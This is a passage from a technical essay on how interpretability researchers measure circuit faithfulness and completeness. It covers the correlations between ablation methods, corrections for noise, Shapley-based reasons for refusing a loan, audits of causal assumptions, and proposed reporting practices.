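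Across the two ablation methods, faithfulness scores correlate at 0.35 and completeness scores at 0.30. These correlations are higher than the 0.15 and 0.20 for pairs that differ in both trait and method, so the names "faithfulness" and "completeness" carry some information. But faithfulness and completeness correlate with each other at 0.60 under mean ablation and 0.55 under resampling, so a score would depend more on the ablation method than on the trait it was supposed to measure.

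We can roughly estimate how much trait and method each contribute by treating each score as the sum of four independent parts: one common to all four scores, one for the trait, one for the method, and a remainder. The average correlation is 0.175 when trait and method both differ, so the common part accounts for 17.5 per cent of the variance. Sharing only a trait raises the average to 0.325, so the trait accounts for another 15 per cent. Sharing only a method raises it to 0.575, so the method accounts for 40 per cent. The remaining 27.5 per cent is mostly noise, since a reliability of 0.80 implies that 20 per cent of the variance is noise.

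With results like these, a researcher who used only mean ablation would find that faithful circuits tend to be complete, and might take this as good evidence for those circuits. Much of the agreement between faithfulness and completeness would disappear under a different ablation.

If same-trait correlations were around 0.7 and the rest around 0.2, there would be a good case for treating faithfulness and completeness as separate properties that both ablations can measure. If all the correlations were around 0.8, faithfulness and completeness would probably be two names for one general property of circuits, and treating them as separate properties would be a jangle error.

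If the same-trait correlations were near zero, the cause would be less clear. Campbell and Fiske list three possibilities: neither method measures the trait, only one of them does, or the trait isn't a single property. The last is quite plausible for faithfulness, because faithfulness scores depend so much on the ablation.

### Correcting for noise

Since noise lowers correlations, researchers who know the reliability of each score can estimate what the correlation would be without random error:

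$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}}$$

For example, if two scores correlate at 0.5 and have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the corrected correlation is $0.5/\sqrt{0.42}$, or about 0.77. The moderate observed correlation may therefore reflect strong agreement between two noisy scores.

The correction doesn't remove method variance, because bias from the method is consistent and so counts towards reliability. In the invented matrix, the correction raises 0.35 to 0.44 and 0.60 to 0.75. The correction can change the conclusion when one method is much noisier than the other, since noise makes the methods appear to agree less than they do.

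Noise can't explain much of the disagreement between the faithfulness measures for concepts. They all had reliabilities of at least 0.9, so correcting for noise would raise a correlation of 0.5 to 0.56 at most. This correction is only approximate for Kendall's tau, but the measures would still be far from perfect agreement.

Using more prompts is better than correcting afterwards. Mechanistic Validity recommends a standard formula, which predicts that a score with a reliability of 0.6 on 50 prompts would have a reliability of 0.75 on 100. This would probably matter for many interpretability scores, given how inconsistent Tomsett and colleagues found faithfulness scores for saliency maps.

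### Similar methods and overlapping scores

Campbell and Fiske wanted the methods to be as different as possible, but mean ablation and resampling are both ablations. Mechanistic Validity doesn't accept zero and mean ablation as an independent pair because they share too many possible sources of error, and the same objection applies here. If both ablations give the same circuits high scores for the wrong reason, every correlation between them will be too high. Researchers could still check whether same-trait correlations exceed different-trait ones, since the shared error would raise both. But a good result would be weaker evidence than agreement between an ablation and a more different method, such as successfully predicting how the model behaves on new kinds of input.

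The type of ablation can also affect which circuits researchers find and can then score. Gao and colleagues found that mean ablation produced much more complete circuits than activation patching, which swaps in activity from a paired prompt and so misses parts that are equally active on both. Researchers should therefore include circuits found with each kind of ablation and also calculate the correlations separately for each group.

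Faithfulness and completeness may also be related by simple arithmetic. Suppose each part of a model adds a fixed amount to the logit difference, regardless of the others. If a circuit supplies 70 per cent of the total, its faithfulness is 0.7. The rest of the model supplies 30 per cent, so the completeness score is 0.3, or 0.7 when subtracted from 1. After that subtraction, the two scores would be identical for every circuit. They can differ only when parts interact, for example when one part is a backup for another. A high correlation under one ablation might therefore mean only that the parts interact little, so a fair test needs tasks where backups are known to exist.

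The two scores also share a baseline and a denominator. This can create a spurious correlation when researchers pool tasks, because an unusually small denominator on one task can make both scores extreme. The problem does not arise when they compare circuits on one task with the same prompts and ablation, since the baseline and denominator are then the same for every circuit.

Software can hide this sort of overlap. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, evaluates them on six "pillars". Two pillars and part of a third use the same normalised faithfulness formula, so agreement among those three is weaker evidence than it might appear.

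### Choosing the circuits

The correlation between two faithfulness scores depends on which circuits are scored. If every circuit in the set is excellent, the differences between them will be small and mostly noise, and even two good measures of faithfulness will hardly correlate. If the set also includes many useless circuits, almost any two scores will correlate because both will be lower for those circuits. Researchers could therefore get a high or a low correlation just by changing which circuits they include.

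When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, claims based on circuits from a search differed in 27 per cent of pairs, compared with 42 per cent for random circuits. Pooling all sizes made the searches seem slightly less consistent than chance, with figures of 73 per cent for the searches and 68 per cent for random circuits of matching sizes. This happened because random circuits with more than 1,000 edges touched every component in the model and so always led to the same claim.

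Holding circuit size constant removes that problem but not the others. It would help to report the matrix once for all the circuits and again for only the better half, because researchers usually have to choose between several fairly good circuits. Correlations in the better half will probably be lower. If the same-trait correlations there fell to nearly zero, the scores could still help reject bad circuits but would be little use for choosing the best circuit.

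Correlations also show only which scores behave alike, not what any of them measures. Artificial models with known mechanisms can help, because researchers can measure, without ablation, how much of the true circuit a candidate contains. If "completeness" scores capture completeness, they should correlate with this measurement more closely than faithfulness scores do, under both mean ablation and resampling.

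The difficulty is that the artificial models Geng and colleagues used, whose known circuits have between 72 and 587 edges, are smaller than GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards. Models built around one known mechanism may also have few backups, which would make it hard to tell faithfulness and completeness apart.

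## What do the disagreements mean, and what should researchers do about them?

Until someone fills in a full matrix, researchers have only scattered comparisons to help them explain why faithfulness scores disagree. At least four explanations are possible, and they lead to different advice.

Young thinks that "faithfulness" refers to several different constructs. The best evidence is that two judges can disagree about the same written reasoning without either making a mistake, because one checks whether it mentions a hint at all and the other checks whether it uses the hint as a reason.

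Shanklin and colleagues treat faithfulness as a single requirement that nobody has fully defined. An explanation is faithful if its claim about the model is accurate, but a set of highlighted words doesn't make a definite claim. Someone has to decide what the highlighting means before anyone can check whether it is accurate. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this decision should depend on the explanation's purpose.

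Another possibility is that what researchers want to measure is clear, but their methods measure it poorly. The misranked circuits that Geng and colleagues found support this view. If a circuit can score higher because it works well with the signals that ablation introduces, part of its score is measurement error.

Finally, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that even an accurate score doesn't identify a mechanism. A score records what happened after an intervention, but researchers need further assumptions to conclude that a particular circuit causes a behaviour, such as that the effect didn't occur through some other pathway.

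| Explanation | What it predicts about correlations |
|---|---|
| Several constructs share a name | Scores for one construct agree across methods, and agree less with scores for the others |
| The definition is unfinished | Scores can conflict even with perfect measurement, but agree once they make the same choices |
| The instruments are poor | Scores agree more as researchers reduce noise and bias |
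| Causal assumptions are missing | Nothing, since scores can agree perfectly and still not support the causal claim |

### Reasons for refusing a loan

Shanklin and colleagues' main example comes from American credit law. A lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant the "principal reasons", and official guidance requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The notice therefore has to be faithful, but the law doesn't prescribe one method for choosing the reasons.

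Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method for choosing which factors to name in the notice when a machine learning model makes the decision. The method compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant and uses a form of Shapley values to divide the difference between their risk scores among factors such as credit history. The notice names the factors with the largest shares.

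The purpose of the notice favours using a reference applicant who only just qualified. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and it should help people see where they fell short. One method in the official guidance similarly compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's method allows this choice, although its researchers' illustration used a stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor.

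Knowing the purpose helps less when factors interact. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, independently of everything else.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in risk score if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
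| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Under the bank's method, a notice with room for two reasons would list missed payments and recent enquiries. Ranking the factors by the right-hand column would give the other two. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the bank's notice would give the applicant no reason to check it, even though correcting it would help more than fixing either listed problem.

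The right-hand column isn't always the better guide. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, fixing only one changes nothing, so this method would give neither factor any credit. Shanklin and colleagues leave open which column to use. Both columns are exact, so better measurement wouldn't bring them closer.

### Auditing causal claims

The case for missing assumptions depends on evidence that interventions can mislead. Lin and Liu cite a 2024 study by Makelov and colleagues in which changing what seemed to be the right direction in a model's activations changed its behaviour as expected. Changing a different direction, at right angles to the first, had the same effect, so the researchers couldn't tell from the first result which direction the model relied on.

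To find out whether papers state the assumptions behind such claims, Lin and Liu audited ten interpretability papers, which they selected to cover several methods. One person coded each paper on four questions. Two other people then coded a set of 30 papers independently, which gives an estimate of how reliable the coding is:

| Question | Result for ten papers | Cohen's kappa for 30 papers |
|---|---|---|
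| Does the abstract make a causal claim and give its basis? | 0 gave a basis, 2 made an explicit claim without one, 8 implied a claim | 0.56 |
| Does the paper state its assumptions? | 0 had a dedicated section, 6 discussed them partly, 4 didn't state them | 0.26 |
| Does it test them? | 0 did so fully, 3 partly, 7 not at all | 0.52 |
| Does it treat a score such as faithfulness as causal support, without separating the score from the assumptions? | 5 did, 3 partly, 2 didn't | 0.43 |

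In the larger audit, 19 of the 30 papers were at fault on the last question if the more lenient coder settled each disagreement, and 26 were if the harsher one did. When another person recoded the 30 papers, agreement with the lenient labels was even lower, with a kappa of 0.25 on this question and 0.08 on whether the papers stated their assumptions.

Lin and Liu rely most on the finding that none of the 30 papers had a dedicated section on assumptions. But the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. They couldn't have found such a section even if it existed, so the larger audit adds almost no evidence on this point beyond the first ten papers. Lin and Liu also argue that the coders' low agreement supports their case, because it shows how unclear the papers are. It may, but a vague coding rule or too little text would also lower agreement.

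At least one verdict on the original ten papers seems harsh. The audit records no test of assumptions in the paper by Wang and colleagues that introduced the 26-head circuit for indirect objects. But they searched for cases where the circuit and the model respond differently to losing the same heads, and reported large failures. This tests whether the circuit includes everything important, which is the first assumption on Lin and Liu's own list for this kind of study.

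Lin and Liu say that their position doesn't depend on the counts. Joshi and colleagues reach a similar position without an audit. They want researchers to name the exact quantity they are estimating, the interventions it covers and the set of explanations that the evidence can't distinguish. Their analogy is two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but can be distinguished with a magnet. Similarly, a circuit's success under one ablation doesn't rule out the other circuits that would also have succeeded.

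### What correlations can settle

Poor instruments must explain some of the disagreements, because the score of the indirect-object circuit changes with the number of prompts that researchers use to compute an average. But they can't explain all of them, because Shanklin and colleagues proved that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can rank explanations in opposite orders even when there is no noise.

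The lopsided disagreements between Young's two judges rule out purely random error, but not a consistent bias in one of them.

Correlations do little to distinguish Young's explanation from Shanklin and colleagues', since both predict conflicts that survive better measurement. The two explanations differ over whether the conflicting scores share a standard of accuracy. Shanklin and colleagues find a shared standard in all eight measures they analyse, because each one checks a claim against the model's output on altered inputs. That result partly reflects their method, which admits only such measures. Their argument is convincing for attributions and rationales, where the same few choices explain most of the conflicts. Young's explanation fits better once the comparison includes written reasoning and circuits. Whether the reasoning mentions a hint, whether the answer depends on the written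 steps, and whether a circuit uses the model's own mechanism are different standards, whatever purpose a researcher chooses.

High correlations can also mislead. Geng and colleagues scored pairs of circuits from automatic searches by KL divergence, logit difference and difference in probability. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons (about 8 per cent), the circuit that did worse on their behavioural test scored better on all three measures, though it did worse by at least five percentage points in only 144. All three scores came from the same runs of the same ablated circuits, so anything that distorted those runs could affect all of them.

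Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, object to any reliance on correlations. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Borsboom's doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* (2003), uses thunder and lightning to show why correlation isn't enough. The loudness of thunder and the brightness of lightning would probably correlate perfectly, because both depend on the same electrical discharge and its distance, but measuring the thunder doesn't measure the lightning. A valid measure can also fail to correlate with what it measures. If a set of rods are all the same length, a perfect ruler's readings can't correlate with length, because the length doesn't vary.

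Both problems apply to circuits. Two scores can correlate because the circuits differ in size, and they can fail to correlate because the circuits are all equally good.

This is only one account of validity, and Larroulet Philippi (2020) notes that there is no consensus on which account to prefer. It is also hard to apply if faithfulness isn't a single attribute. Borsboom would call a score that combines several attributes an *index* instead of a measurement. Socioeconomic status, for instance, combines income, education and neighbourhood, and researchers choose what to include based on convention and usefulness. The geometric mean of four reasoning scores in *CASE* looks like an index, which is fine as long as nobody treats it as a measurement of one underlying property.

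The causal condition is easier to test in interpretability than in psychology, because researchers can damage a known circuit, while nobody can lower a person's intelligence by a known amount to see whether their IQ score falls. When Geng and colleagues damaged known circuits, their agreement score usually fell, but in one artificial model it barely changed. That result is better evidence of what the agreement score measures than a correlation with another ablation score would be.

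### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is to use more specific names, such as "rate of mentioning the hint" or "performance with only the circuit intact". An official vocabulary can add to the confusion if it reuses old words. In their review of the field, Barez and colleagues propose five standard dimensions for evaluating explanations, including completeness, which they measure partly by how much of the model's performance the identified components recover. Marks and colleagues call something very similar faithfulness, and their own completeness score is best at 0. A reader who saw a completeness score of 0.9 would need to know whose definition applied to tell whether the result was good or bad. Names that describe the procedure avoid this confusion, but they are clumsy, and a field with a separate name for every procedure would have Bridgman's problem of lacking shared questions.

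Young recommends using at least two classifiers, publishing their exact prompts and reporting a range, such as "69.7 to 82.6 per cent". This needn't be expensive, since running Claude Sonnet 4 on all 10,276 cases cost $48.99. But a range makes sense when there is uncertainty about one quantity. If mention and dependence are separate constructs, as Young argues, two labelled figures would be clearer. The range also covers only the classifiers that researchers happened to try.

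Mahale goes much further, in a proposal for the technical documentation that the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. A company would list every defensible combination of settings, run them all and report what share lead to the most common claim. Even at the loosest tolerance Mahale considers, that share would have to be at least 80 per cent. For GPT-2 small and indirect objects, it was 41 per cent. The exact share deserves some caution because it depends on which combinations produce a usable circuit. More than half of Mahale's didn't, and 52 per cent of those that did used one metric, comprehensiveness, compared with a quarter of all the combinations in the design.

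Lin and Liu propose that authors say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it and list the assumptions in a numbered section. For each core assumption, authors would provide a test, a sensitivity analysis or a description of what would count against it. They would also explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. Lin and Liu expect critics to object that authors will fill the section with boilerplate, and reply that reviewers should learn to recognise it. That seems optimistic, given that their own two coders disagreed on 43 per cent of the papers about whether the assumptions were stated. A written list would still give critics specific assumptions to challenge. Economists have long followed a similar norm, though Lin and Liu acknowledge that it didn't end disputes in economics.

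Shared benchmarks make scores comparable by fixing the settings, but fixing one or two isn't enough. When Mahale compared only combinations with the same metric, the share of pairs with conflicting claims fell from 73 to 59 per cent. Fixing any other single choice left it at 70 per cent or more. Researchers can also easily fix the wrong setting. The type of ablation and corrupted prompt explained most of the variation in circuit size. The metric explained less than 1 per cent of it but mattered most for the claims.

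A more serious objection is that early standardisation may lock in a poor measure. Researchers will design search methods to raise whatever score a benchmark rewards, and those methods will end up exploiting the score's faults. Mahale cites work showing that people can inflate sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores without changing the model's predictions or the explanations. Shared software can also spread errors. One of the seven search objectives in the library Mahale used crashed every time it ran on the library's own standard task. MIB has already had to split faithfulness into two measures, which suggests that it is too early to settle on a formula. A safer standard would require researchers to publish each circuit's raw outputs on every prompt, under several ablations. This would take more computing and storage, but anyone who later devised a better score could apply it to the old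 results.

If researchers justify a score by its use, they don't need to find one score that suits everyone. This works best where an explanation has a definite audience and rules, as a credit notice does. Even there, the purposes can conflict, and a company could choose the purpose that favours its preferred score. Much circuit research isn't done for a particular user, so researchers can't justify a score this way, though they can still report exactly what they did.

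### Rewriting "87 per cent faithful"

Take the claim "this circuit is 87 per cent faithful", which could describe Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit. A more informative version would be:

One test of a 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit with that head's average output on similar prompts with unrelated names, and left all MLPs running. The model's average logit difference on indirect-object sentences fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's average preference for the right name.

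This is longer, but it shows that the score is for the heads and the MLPs together and that it comes from mean ablation. It also gives the two raw numbers, so anyone who knows the fully ablated model's score can convert the percentage to the scale used in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. On that scale, the circuit's faithfulness would be 85 per cent if the fully ablated model scored 0.5, and 78 per cent if it scored 1.5.

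The authors should also report how many prompts they used and how much the result varied between them, since this circuit's score differs widely from prompt to prompt. *CircuitKIT* is a good example. Its standard set-up uses 256 examples to find a circuit and 256 to evaluate it, repeats the search on three samples of the data, and reports negative ratios instead of setting them to zero.

Comparing a circuit with a random set of components of the same size would also help. In one of Korznikov and colleagues' examples, removing 11 random neurons left the predicted word with 99.8 per cent of its original probability, so a large drop after removing an 11-neuron circuit would suggest that those particular neurons matter. For the indirect-object circuit, the equivalent test would be to keep 26 random heads and measure how much of the logit difference remained.

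None of these additions would justify saying that the circuit is *how* GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects. That claim holds only if the averaged signals neither help nor hinder the circuit and nothing important lies outside it. The large gaps that Wang and colleagues found in their completeness search count against the second condition. The evidence supports the narrower claim that these heads, together with the MLPs, are enough to preserve most of the model's average preference for the right name under this ablation.
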